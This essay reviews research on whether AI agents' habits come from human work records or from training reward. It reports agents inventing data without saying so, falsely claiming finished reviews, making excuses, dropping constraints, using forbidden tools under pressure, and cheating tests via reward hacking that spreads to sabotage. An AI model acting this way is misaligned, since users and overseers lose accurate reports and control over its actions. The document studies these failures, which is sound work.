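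Larger models may also find rare actions more easily than the toy models did. A commercial agent can reason in words before it acts, so it might decide to phone purchasing even if few clerks in its records did. Predictions based on how often an action appears in the records would then be too low. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on ordinary text. After one failure, its final version switched tools 95% of the time for pairs that it associated weakly and 74% for pairs that it associated strongly, so the associations it had learned from text still reduced switching. But it won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid replies, and the researchers couldn't train it further on the game.

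A developer could test the count on a real agent by measuring, before reinforcement learning, how often the agent confirms a changed price and then completes the job. If it does so once in 1,000 attempts, about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, and 35 successful groups would take about 35,000 attempts. If it does so once in 100,000 attempts, they would take about 3.5 million. The true threshold for a real agent could be much higher or lower than 35, but the rarer success would still require about 100 times as many attempts, as long as the developer rewards only the final result and adds no demonstrations.

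## How agents and people do the same tasks

Experiments that vary an agent's training can show where its work patterns come from, but most of them use puzzles and small models. Comparing trained agents with people shows which patterns appear in ordinary work, but not where they come from.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compares people and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design. The tasks included matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. For each task, the researchers hired three freelancers with relevant training and current jobs in the field, 48 in all, who could use any software they liked. Four agent set-ups attempted the same tasks: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, the commercial agent Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands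 with GPT-4o and with Claude Sonnet 4.

### From clicks to comparable steps

The raw recordings were hard to compare. A human session contained 5,831 mouse and keyboard actions on average, or 981 after the researchers merged consecutive keypresses and scrolls. An agent's attempt contained 34, partly because an agent can write a whole file in one action. The researchers therefore turned both kinds of recording into workflows, which list the steps and the purpose of each:

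1. Software compared consecutive screenshots and cut the recording wherever the screen changed a lot, for example when a worker switched from a browser to a spreadsheet.
2. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, merged neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose. Widening a column, making a header bold and adding borders became one formatting step.
3. The model described the purpose of each piece and grouped the pieces into larger steps, up to the whole task.
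4. For each pair of workers, the model matched steps with the same purpose, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

The similarity between two workflows is the share of their combined steps that have a match in the other workflow. If a clerk takes five steps and an agent takes four, and each of the agent's steps matches a different one of the clerk's, then eight of the nine steps match, or 89%. A second measure is the share of matched steps that come in the same order.

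The likeness scores are probably somewhat too high because the descriptions of agents' steps often just repeated the task instructions. For example, the model described one step as writing a program to extract data from five receipts, although the agent had made up the five entries. That description would match the step of a person who had actually extracted the data.

### The same outline with different tools

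Human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps, and the matched steps came in the same order 99.8% of the time. The first figure depends on which pairs count. The paper's appendix gives 74.6% for all human-agent pairs, and about 84% for pairs in which the agent reached the end of the task and the person worked without AI. Workflows from different people matched at 83.5%. An agent that reaches the end of a task therefore follows roughly the same outline as another person would.

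Agents and people worked most alike in engineering, with 90.0% similarity, and least alike in design, with 72.1%. The design result wasn't statistically distinguishable from 50%, which the researchers treated as chance. People doing design work browsed templates and moved elements around a canvas, while agents set up software and wrote code for a page.

Even when agents and people followed the same broad steps, they mostly differed in the details. Wang and colleagues compared the smaller steps inside each matched step and found that agents matched people who had used programs 34.9% of the time, but matched people who hadn't used them only 7.1% of the time.

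The agents wrote programs for almost everything, with a program-use rate of 93.8%. According to the appendix, the exceptions were attempts that got stuck looking for files before the work began. People processed data in Excel and made slides in PowerPoint, while agents mainly used Python and the command line for both. For the company web page, one version of OpenHands drew an image with a Python library and the other wrote HTML. ChatGPT Agent tried the design program Figma during one task, spent many steps working out how to use it, and went back to writing code.

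The agents' work was clearly worse. The researchers scored each attempt with automatic checks at several points in the task:

| Kind of task | People's success rate | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation and administration | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | 91.7% | 60.6% |
| All tasks | 84.6% | 47.3% |

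The agents got their worst results in engineering, where their outline was 90% like the human one, so following the human outline doesn't mean doing the work correctly. Many of the engineering failures came from setting up software, starting servers or getting into the test websites. The checks also didn't cover some differences in quality. Two of the three people who designed the company web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent made a version for laptops only.

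The agents were much faster and cheaper. On tasks that both groups completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, compared with $0.94 for OpenHands on GPT-4o and $2.39 on Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' costs don't include having a person check the results, which would be hard to skip at a success rate of about half.

### The invented bills

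One administrative task was to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet. People found this trivial, but the agents struggled to read the images. In one attempt, the agent made up plausible numbers and delivered a finished spreadsheet. It did not mention inventing the numbers, even in its written reasoning. The researchers suspect that training that rewards any final output may encourage this behaviour.

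The researchers then gave the agent a workflow extracted from a person's recording of the same task. This time the agent looked at the bills one at a time, took the data from each and combined them in a spreadsheet, and its result was correct. It could evidently read the bills well enough, but hadn't found a reliable method. Adding records of human work to an agent's context can therefore improve its method without further training, although this is a single case and the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

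The same remedy did little for a data-analysis task in which Manus couldn't navigate to the right files. The agent probably already had the procedure but couldn't carry it out. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

One of the human workers also tried to process the bills with a program. This person searched for text-recognition software but gave up after seeing that it read the bills badly. Someone who knew only how humans failed at this task would have expected an unfinished spreadsheet rather than a complete one full of invented amounts.

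### Newer comparisons

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are far behind the models of late 2026, so these success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The way agents work may have changed less. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 16 people and two agent set-ups doing 30 computer tasks. Eight of the people were blind and used a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. One agent worked in the ordinary way and the other through a screen reader.

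The researchers labelled every action at several levels, from single clicks to the goal of the task. They then scored how similar two recordings were, from 0 to 100, by how often the same short runs of labels occurred in both. The table compares the ordinary agent with the sighted people:

| Level | Agent and people | People among themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, keypresses and other inputs | 42.8 | 86.2 |
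| Methods, such as opening or editing something | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Goals | 77.5 | 76.8 |

Broad labels can't explain the whole pattern. They make matches easier, and there were only 14 for methods, but there were even fewer for basic inputs, where similarity was low. The result agrees with Wang and colleagues', although this agent worked through the screen with mouse and keyboard. It still typed for longer without interruption than people did. When it stopped typing, it almost always selected something directly as its next action, whereas people moved around the interface about half the time.

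The agents also pursued fewer side goals, such as looking for help or closing spare windows. The ordinary agent had 45 distinct goals across its recordings and the sighted people had 86, but that compares one agent with eight people, each of whom could add their own goals. The average per recording is a fairer comparison, at 1.17 goals for the screen-reader agent and about 1.5 for people. The agents didn't drop every optional step, since the ordinary agent checked its results more often than the sighted people did.

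In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), people and an agent did 84 tasks in keyboard-controlled, text-based programs. The agent's route resembled a person's about as much as two people's routes resembled each other. But moving around made up 42.4% of people's input and 14.2% of the agent's, and deleting made up 8.2% of people's input and 0.9% of the agent's.

*TerminalWorld* (2026) tested eight leading models from the first half of 2026 on command-line tasks reconstructed from recordings uploaded by developers. On tasks the agents solved, the median overlap between their commands and those in the human-derived solution was 21.4%. Overlap is the number of shared commands divided by the total number of different commands in the two lists, so two lists of five commands with two in common would score only 25%. An agent's list also includes the commands it used to explore the environment, which a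 cleaned-up solution may omit. Without knowing the overlap between two people solving the same task, we can't tell whether 21.4% is unusually low.

In a task that involved recovering a password from a recording of network traffic, the human solution used the program ettercap, while agents used tshark and Python. In another task, an agent that had to produce a DjVu document spent 56 turns building the file's binary structure by hand and never tried the two DjVu programs already installed on the machine. In 55.3% of failed attempts, the agents never used a specialised tool that was part of the human solution.

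Agents may lack some human habits because they don't need them. Blind users silenced their screen reader 3.26 times per 100 actions, while the screen-reader agent did so 0.02 times, presumably because speech doesn't distract a model. Wang and colleagues noticed that people, but not agents, reread the instructions during long tasks, perhaps because they had forgotten details. In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compared people and agents working out what a compiled program does, people renamed parts of the program and added notes as they went. The best agent attempts contained no such edits, possibly because everything the agent had learned was still in its context. This is only tentative evidence, because the study picked the best attempts for this comparison. But if the explanation is right, a habit that compensates for the limits of human memory could be common in the records and still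 not appear in the agent.

### What pull requests show

Software allows much larger comparisons because developers keep a public record of their changes. In a pull request, a contributor proposes a change to a shared program, and someone responsible for the project merges it into the main code or rejects it, often after comments and revisions.

In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) collected 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Agents had left traces in 18,375 of them, such as a branch name beginning with "codex/" or a line naming Claude as co-author. They counted the other 95,759 as human. They then compared how often each group added, modified or deleted automated tests in pull requests of the same size within the same project.

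The differences below are odds ratios. If people add a test in 40% of pull requests, the odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises those odds to 1, a rate of 50%. The ranges below cover tests linked to the changed code, unlinked tests, and pull requests that change only tests.

| Change to tests | Odds ratio, agent to human | Difference per 100 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 1.50–1.58 | 7 to 10 more |
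| Modifying | 0.70–0.76 | 5 to 8 fewer |
| Deleting | 0.51–0.77 | 1 to 4 fewer |

The tests that agents added looked much like the ones people wrote. Among tests that contained checks, agents' tests averaged 2.39 checks and people's averaged 2.36. In a typical project, tests in both groups were about 12 lines long. In agent pull requests, 6.4% of added tests contained no check of their own, compared with 10.6% in human ones. The structure of tests varied more between projects than between agents and people. This may be because agents copy the conventions of the code they are working on, or because developers correct the agents' work.

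In a typical project, 55.0% of agent pull requests changed tests, compared with 45.8% of human ones. When the researchers pooled all the projects, the figures were nearly equal, at 60.1% and 59.4%, because agents do more of their work in projects that test less.

Pooling data across projects can mislead. Suppose people include tests 80% of the time in one project and 30% in another, while agents include them 85% and 40% of the time. If 90% of the human work is in the first project and 90% of the agent work is in the second, the pooled rates are 75% for people and 44.5% for agents, even though agents include tests more often in both projects.

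Milanese, Salzano and colleagues' *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026), an earlier study of four programming languages by much the same team, pooled its data. When a pull request changed both tests and other code, the odds ratio was 1.79 for adding tests and 0.34 for modifying them. The newer study found smaller effects in the same direction, and its design is more trustworthy.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones and tracked the new functions and classes, the named building blocks of a program, in each group. Developers or agents later removed 7.33% of those written by agents and 4.10% of those written by people. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's.

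The medians, including the three days for agents' code, cover only code that someone removed, and about 93% of the agents' new functions and classes survived the study period. Pham and Ghaleb also combined data from different projects. They suggest that agents' code changes sooner because agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly anyway. Milanese and colleagues cite a study by Sawada and colleagues, which found that files written by agents needed maintenance less often than files written by people, so it isn't clear that agents' code is generally short-lived.

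### Who gets which task

None of these studies assigned tasks to agents and people at random, and the type of task is probably the most serious confound. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found that developers of Python projects use agents mostly for repetitive, well-structured work. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, new features made up 43% of agent pull requests and 28% of human ones. Developers usually write new tests for a new feature and edit existing tests when they change existing code, so agents could add more tests and modify fewer even if they did each task exactly as a developer would. Milanese and colleagues controlled for the project and the size of the change, but not for the type or difficulty of the task.

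There may also be a real difference in how agents and people treat old tests. Writing a new test requires little knowledge beyond the change at hand, but modifying an old one requires working out what it was for. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which coding agents could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. An agent that works from error messages would get none from those tests.

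Human editing is another problem, since a merged pull request includes any changes developers made before accepting it. In the Java study, there was little time to revise agent pull requests during review, as half were merged within about 36 minutes of being opened, compared with nearly ten hours for human ones. But developers may have corrected the agents' work before opening the pull requests, and they chose which ones to merge. The results therefore describe agents and developers working together and can't show what an agent would have submitted alone.

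The human group also contains some agent work, because not everyone who uses an agent leaves a trace. If this happened at random, it would make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that agents add tests 50% of the time and people 40%, and that agents wrote a fifth of the pull requests counted as human. The measured human rate would be 42%, and the gap would shrink from 10 points to 8. But hidden use is unlikely to be random. For example, developers might leave no trace more often on small fixes, which could bias the results in either direction.

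The workflow comparison has a milder version of this problem, since 24.5% of the human workflows involved AI tools. Most of these workers used AI for a single step, and their workflows were still a 76.8% match with those of unaided workers. The match was only 40.3% for workers who let AI do the whole task, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging instead. Company archives from 2026 presumably contain a lot of this AI-assisted work, so a model trained on them would learn partly from other models.

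### Why the outline matches and the tools differ

The shared order of steps is weak evidence that agents inherited it from human work data, because the task often forces that order. For example, a data file has to be opened before its contents can be charted. This could also explain why agents and people match less closely in design, where there are many ways to reach an acceptable result.

*Beyond Task Completion* reports that the agent's route tended to be more like people's on tasks where people's routes were more like each other, with rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.63. This further supports the idea that the task forces everyone to take the same route. However, people may also agree because they all learned the same convention, which an agent could have picked up from the records. The correlation doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

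The screen-reader comparison can isolate the effect of the interface because the tasks stayed the same. Blind people needed 2.9 times as many actions as sighted people, and the screen-reader agent needed 3.0 times as many as the ordinary agent. The interface probably explains why the increases were similar, since moving through a page element by element takes more actions for anyone. This could occur without the agent copying blind users' habits.

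The preference for programs has at least three possible explanations:

- **Code-heavy training data.** Models learn from vast amounts of code, often with the steps that led to it. The agents may have inherited programmers' methods and applied them to jobs that designers and clerks do by hand.
- **The tools supplied.** All four agents could run commands, and OpenHands was built mainly for coding. An agent without a command line would have to use the screen.
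- **Reward.** Automatic graders are easiest to build for code, so agents may have had more practice at programming. Programs also suit what these agents do well. Writing a long script can take a single action, while clicking requires the agent to find the right button in an image, so programs probably earn reward more often.

The comparisons suggest that the tools are not the whole explanation. The agents could also click and type, and ChatGPT Agent gave up on Figma after trying it. Still, the harness affects how an agent works. In *TerminalWorld*, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 10.6 turns per task with one harness and 41.5 with another, while its success rate barely changed.

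The DjVu case also shows that agents sometimes choose programming when another method would be better, since the installed tools would have been much easier to use. The agent may not have known what the tools were for, or it may have programmed out of habit, which it could have learned in training from the records or from earlier reward.

None of these comparisons can separate the effects of training data from those of reward, because none of them varied either one. Agents' detailed steps were closest to those of people who used programs, but this doesn't show that agents inherited those steps from human work data. As Wang and colleagues point out, two workers who use the same tool will take similar small steps wherever they learned to use it.

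Researchers could separate the two causes by training one copy of a base model on demonstrations that use programs and another copy on demonstrations of the same tasks done through the screen, then giving both copies the same reinforcement learning. The base model would already have been trained on a lot of code, though, so a full test would also have to vary the pretraining text.

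## Shortcuts, excuses and false reports: copied from people or taught by reward

Some of the agent failures that users complain about most look like bad human habits. Agents stop early, make excuses and report work they haven't done. If they learned these habits from people, developers could look for a remedy in the records of human work used for training. But cleaner records might change little if the habits came from graders rewarding them.

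Two essays from April 2026 describe much the same behaviour in AI agents but explain it differently. Andreas Påhlsson-Notini's *Less human AI agents, please* traces it to the agents' human origin. Påhlsson-Notini complains of a "lack of stringency, lack of patience, lack of focus", and of agents that "start negotiating with reality" when they face hard constraints (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mainly blames poor grading.

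### Four familiar failures

Greenblatt's account is based mostly on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, working on tasks that were very hard or hard to check, often for long periods without supervision. Greenblatt expects the problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming, where a person follows the work closely.

On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, especially where a gap wouldn't be obvious. Greenblatt added a program that kept the agent from stopping until it wrote a sentence promising that it had completed a checklist. Sometimes the agent wrote the sentence without completing the checklist.

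Agents also made excuses. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, the working agent cited time limits that didn't exist or described the gap as future work. If it had clearly failed, it tended to blame something outside its control, for example by calling a difficult result impossible.

In other cases an agent overstated its results. One agent ran an existing script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt later asked about the machines, the agent readily explained that the script had failed.

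Finally, agents dropped constraints. When a hard task had complicated conditions, they often solved an easier version and didn't always mention the change. The easier version was usually worthless. Anthropic reported related behavior in October 2026. Claude had taken unintended actions during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### How often agents misreport their work

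One user's impressions can't show how common these failures are, but later studies have measured some of them in newer models. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as checking a billing service for security flaws or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context, and the researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. They then compared the report with the log of what the agent had done, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that occurred only in that file.

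In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. When reporting on these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of cases, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models within the Claude and GPT families did no better.

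The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had seen part of every file missed 32.4%. These rates don't apply to office work in general, because the researchers made the jobs demanding after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

The harness may influence whether an agent that hasn't completed a review makes a false claim or leaves the gap unmentioned. All seven models that ran in Claude Code, from four developers, made explicit false claims in 52% to 74% of their incomplete reviews and left the gap unmentioned in at most 22%. In the other harnesses, agents left it unmentioned in 30% to 66%. But the models also differed between harnesses, so the harness may not explain all of the difference.

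Agents also make false reports after doing a good deal of real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 235 of the unfaithful claims it examined (69.3%) as overstating success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong branch, so the requested change never reached the pull request. That could be an honest mistake, since an agent can report something false without having any sign that it is false.

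Agents also sometimes continue for too long. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took repair tasks that agents could normally solve and added obstacles that only outside help could remove. They tested eight leading models across 19,371 trajectories. In nearly every run that needed help, the agent collected enough evidence to see this, yet about a third of these runs continued until their budget ran out. Giving agents a tool to request help cut that share from 34.0% to 6.7%.

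Reward may explain why agents give up on feasible reviews but persist with impossible repairs. A review with gaps may still earn full marks, and if nearly all practice tasks are solvable, an agent gains nothing by learning to ask for help. General laziness, whether or not it is inherited from people, wouldn't explain both behaviours.

### What each explanation predicts

Human records contain many examples from which a model could learn these habits. People close tickets too early, hide delays in status reports, and abandon projects and leave behind a list of future work. A model that predicts such documents well must be able to produce them.

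Someone grading a hard task may have to rely on the agent's own account of its work, so a confident report can score better than an honest one. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human ratings made models more convincing to evaluators without making them correspondingly more accurate.

Reward could also teach an agent the wrong idea of success even if no one grades its reports. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to carry out business tasks in a company's management software. It almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. The software returned an error if the agent misspelt a field name, but not if it broke company policy. The researchers suggest that training on code had taught the agent to treat a program that runs as a completed job, but they didn't test this by changing the training.

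The table shows what we should expect if each failure comes only from people or only from reward.

| Failure and source | In the base model | During reinforcement learning | With a better grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early: people | Ends jobs about where people do | Changes only if stopping affects the score | Common at first, then rarer |
| Stopping early: reward | Rarely ends jobs too soon | Increases where unfinished work scores well | Stays rare |
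| Excuses: people | Gives the excuses people give | Keeps excuses that cost nothing | Persist if the grader ignores them |
| Excuses: reward | Gives few excuses | Learns the ones that satisfy graders | Stay rare if they earn nothing |
| Overstating: people | Overstates about as often as people | Stays near the human rate if reports don't affect the score | Falls once false reports lose points |
| Overstating: reward | Mostly reports accurately | Increases where the grader sees only the report | Stays low |
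| Dropping constraints: people | Drops the ones people drop | Keeps doing so if it costs nothing | Falls for the constraints that the grader checks |
| Dropping constraints: reward | Has no such habit | Drops whichever ones the grader doesn't check | Doesn't develop for checked constraints |

To test whether models copy false reports from people or learn them from reward, researchers could give a base model the log of an unfinished job, have it write the final report, and count how often it describes the job as complete. They could then repeat the test on versions saved during reinforcement learning with a weak grader. Switching to a better grader would be less informative, because false reports that lose points should eventually become rarer wherever the habit came from.

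Recent web text includes reports that earlier agents wrote, so if a new base model often overstated its work, it might have learned this from agents rather than people. The results of this test would be clearer with a base model trained on text from before agents were common.

### Deadlines and repetitive work

Agents that cut corners under pressure may have learned to do so from people, who sometimes do the same. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents behave under pressure in 979 scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one dangerous. The instructions forbade the dangerous tool and explained the harm it would do, but the safe tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to twelve increasingly urgent messages. Depending on the version, these concerned deadlines, money, scarce resources,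 the agent's replacement, an offer of more power or a lack of supervision.

Averaged over twelve models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any such message and in 46.9% by the end. Pressure may not explain the whole increase, because the agents also had many more chances to use the tool, with one round without pressure and up to twelve more with it. As with skipped checks in a long job, a small probability p in each round adds up. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one use in thirteen rounds is 1 − (1 − p)¹³.

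| Model | First round, no pressure | By the end | Thirteen rounds at the first-round rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

The figures in the last column would be lower if some scenarios were more tempting than others. Of the twelve models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool more often than repeated chances at a constant rate could explain. More than 90% of GPT-4o's uses came immediately after a message, which suggests that the messages had some effect, but a neutral reminder to finish the task might have had the same effect. A fairer comparison would be between agents sent twelve urgent messages and agents sent twelve neutral ones.

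Agents often explained their choice by citing the pressure, but more often by citing the need to complete the task. Citing pressure sounds human, but the forbidden tool was also the only one that worked, so an agent trained to complete tasks might choose it anyway. Giving the dangerous tool a harmless name raised the average from 46.9% to 64.2% even though the warnings about it stayed the same, which looks unlike human behaviour.

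An experiment on repetitive work gives somewhat better evidence of inheritance, but for opinions rather than shortcuts. Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reports on 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent summarised a technical document for a simulated manager. Half had their work accepted quickly with clear feedback. The other half had to revise adequate work five or six times, and the manager never explained what was wrong. The experiment also varied the pay, the manager's manner and whether low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

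After the repeated revisions, agents were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in. The shift was only about 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future versions of themselves. Agents given easy work shifted in the same direction after reading notes from the harder condition.

Graders are unlikely to have rewarded these models for criticising the system after tedious work, so the association probably comes from human writing. But people also often complain about unequal pay, curt managers and threats of replacement, and these had no large effect, so the agents reproduced only part of the human pattern. The design combined repetition with unexplained rejection, so either could have caused the shift. Free Systems measured the agents' stated attitudes, not the quality of their work, and an agent that criticises the system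 may still write a good summary.

### Desperation and cheating on tests

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for the causes of shortcuts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. To find a characteristic pattern for each emotion, they recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it by emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

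In one test, the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work for other lists. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the desperation pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and weakened once the tests passed.

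The researchers also artificially strengthened the patterns while the model worked on similar tasks. Strengthening desperation made it cheat more often, and strengthening calm made it cheat less, which shows that the desperation pattern affects cheating. With stronger desperation, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical, so a reader of the log would have seen no sign of the pattern.

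Anthropic found that the model learned these patterns from predicting text, and that later training changed when they became active. Human writing therefore contributes something to this kind of cheating, but it is less clear that the model learned to cheat from stories about desperate people. Reinforcement learning might instead have taught the shortcut and linked it to a pattern that was already active after repeated failure. Applying the same intervention to the base model and to versions saved during training would help determine when the link formed.

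### Reward hacking that spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published strong evidence for the effect of reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how they used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with graders that the models could fool. The models learned to fool the graders, then began to misbehave outside these tasks, for example by sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. According to Smyth and colleagues, standard safety training afterwards removed the misconduct in chat-like tests, but not in tests of agents.

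Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and told the model about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran, or recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. For comparison, they trained other copies in a version of the environment where these tricks didn't work.

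The models that learned to cheat eventually cheated in almost every attempt. They also behaved worse in unrelated tests, including one where an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. Models that never learned to cheat did not get worse in these tests. All the models started with the same human records, so the difference came from the reward. But the hints made cheating easy to find, so the experiment can't show how often models would find it without them.

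The spread from cheating to other misconduct probably depends on human text as well. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, models still learned to cheat, but their other behaviour stayed about as good as that of models that never learned to cheat. As with the insecure code, Jose and Stastny think the text the models were first trained on had linked cheating to wider wrongdoing. The remedy may not be reliable, since Golechha and colleagues, who also reproduced the spread of misconduct, found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

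### How records and reward can act together

A second experiment by Jose and Stastny shows how an effect can require both causes. They wrote about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, then rewarded both this copy and an ordinary one for cheating on the programming problems. They then asked both copies ethical questions and measured how often each reasoned from consequences.

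| Training | Reasoning from consequences |
|---|---|
| Neither documents nor reward for cheating | Baseline |
| Documents only | No substantial increase |
| Reward for cheating only | No substantial increase |
| Documents, then reward for cheating | Clear increase |

The documents created an association, but it affected the model's answers only after reward had taught the model to cheat. Neither the documents nor the reward would have produced the result alone. A habit that appears only during reinforcement learning can therefore meet the definition of inheritance, since the agent would not have developed it if the records had been different.

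Records can also determine how quickly reward takes effect. Suppose that an agent has done only part of a job. An honest report earns an average score of s. A false report of complete success earns 1, unless the grader discovers the truth and gives 0, which happens with probability c. Overstating then pays whenever

1 − c > s.

If an honest report of partial work gets a reward of 0.3, the grader has to detect more than 70% of false reports before honesty has the higher expected reward. If partial work gets no reward, as with many pass-or-fail graders, a false report has the higher expected reward unless the grader detects every one.

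If the agent overstates its work with probability q, reward changes its underlying preference for overstating at the rate q(1 − q)(1 − c − s), as in the earlier choice between asking purchasing and overwriting an order. With c at 50% and s at 0.3, the last factor is 0.2, so the agent overstates more often as training continues. An agent that starts by overstating 5% of its reports will at first learn the habit about 48 times as fast as one that starts at 0.1%. The initial tendency to overstate can therefore come from the records, but the grader determines whether it grows.

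Jose and Stastny saw a similar effect when they trained a model on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. This model learned to cheat sooner and more reliably than the original model, doing so within 10 to 15 training steps in nearly every run. The documents also described the tricks, so either the descriptions or the approval could have sped up learning.

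The documents were meant to stop the cheating from spreading to other behaviour, but they didn't. The model that had read them spoke more favourably of reward hacking, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse in the other tests than models that hadn't read them. Adding well-meant records to the training data could therefore worsen a failure that training rewards, even if the model appears to have accepted the intended lesson.

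### One unfinished refactoring

One of Greenblatt's examples allows a closer comparison of the two explanations. Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to "async" code, which can switch between jobs while some wait. It also had to make the program interruptible at various points and test the changes. The agent wrote async versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The agent didn't make the program interruptible or do any testing. The existing tests passed because the code they exercised hadn't changed.

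In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had carried out the conversion, it said it hadn't. Greenblatt then told it to remove the old versions. It did only part of this and again didn't mention what it had left undone.

The wording of the excuse is probably inherited. Programmers often keep old functions so that other software doesn't break, and they give that reason in nearly the same words as the excuse. A model trained on records in which nobody kept old code for this reason would be unlikely to produce the excuse. Programmers also leave conversions half finished, so the plan might come from the records too.

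Reward better explains which parts the agent left out. Automatic tests are a common way to grade code, and the agent kept the old tests passing while skipping work they didn't cover. Greenblatt suspects it avoided removing the old functions partly because the tests used them. During training, it may have lost points for changing tests or making them fail. The agent's quick admission also fits this account, because an agent that had learned only to write reports that look complete would have no reason to keep hiding unfinished work, unlike a person who had hidden it deliberately.

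The usual timing of early stopping also suggests that it isn't simply copied from people. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached its context limit. Human workers have no such limit. An agent that exceeded it during training may have failed the task, so finishing early could have been safer. Something learned from people may still contribute. Anthropic observed the desperation pattern in Claude when the model detected that it was using up its token budget deep into a programming session.

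These details favour reward as the main reason for the unfinished work and human records as the source of the excuse. That is still a judgement from one anecdote, and the agent may simply have found the conversion too hard. An experiment could settle the matter by training four copies of a model, combining two kinds of records with two graders:

- In one set of records, programmers admit when a conversion is incomplete. In the other, they describe the same incomplete work as finished.
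- One grader runs only the old tests. The other also checks that the program uses the new functions and compares the report with the log.

Researchers would measure how often each copy reports an unfinished conversion as complete, before reinforcement learning and at intervals during it. If false reports became more common under the weak grader regardless of which records a copy had learned from, reward would be enough to produce them. If copies trained with the same grader continued to make false reports at different rates, the records would matter. False reports might also become more common only in the copy with both the misleading records and the weak grader, as in the experiment on ethical reasoning.

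OpenAI has come closest to a real test of better grading. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. It said it reduced the problem by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. But when OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models left a review incomplete, they falsely claimed to have completed it in 48.4% of runs, and 93.6% of their reports were misleading in some way.

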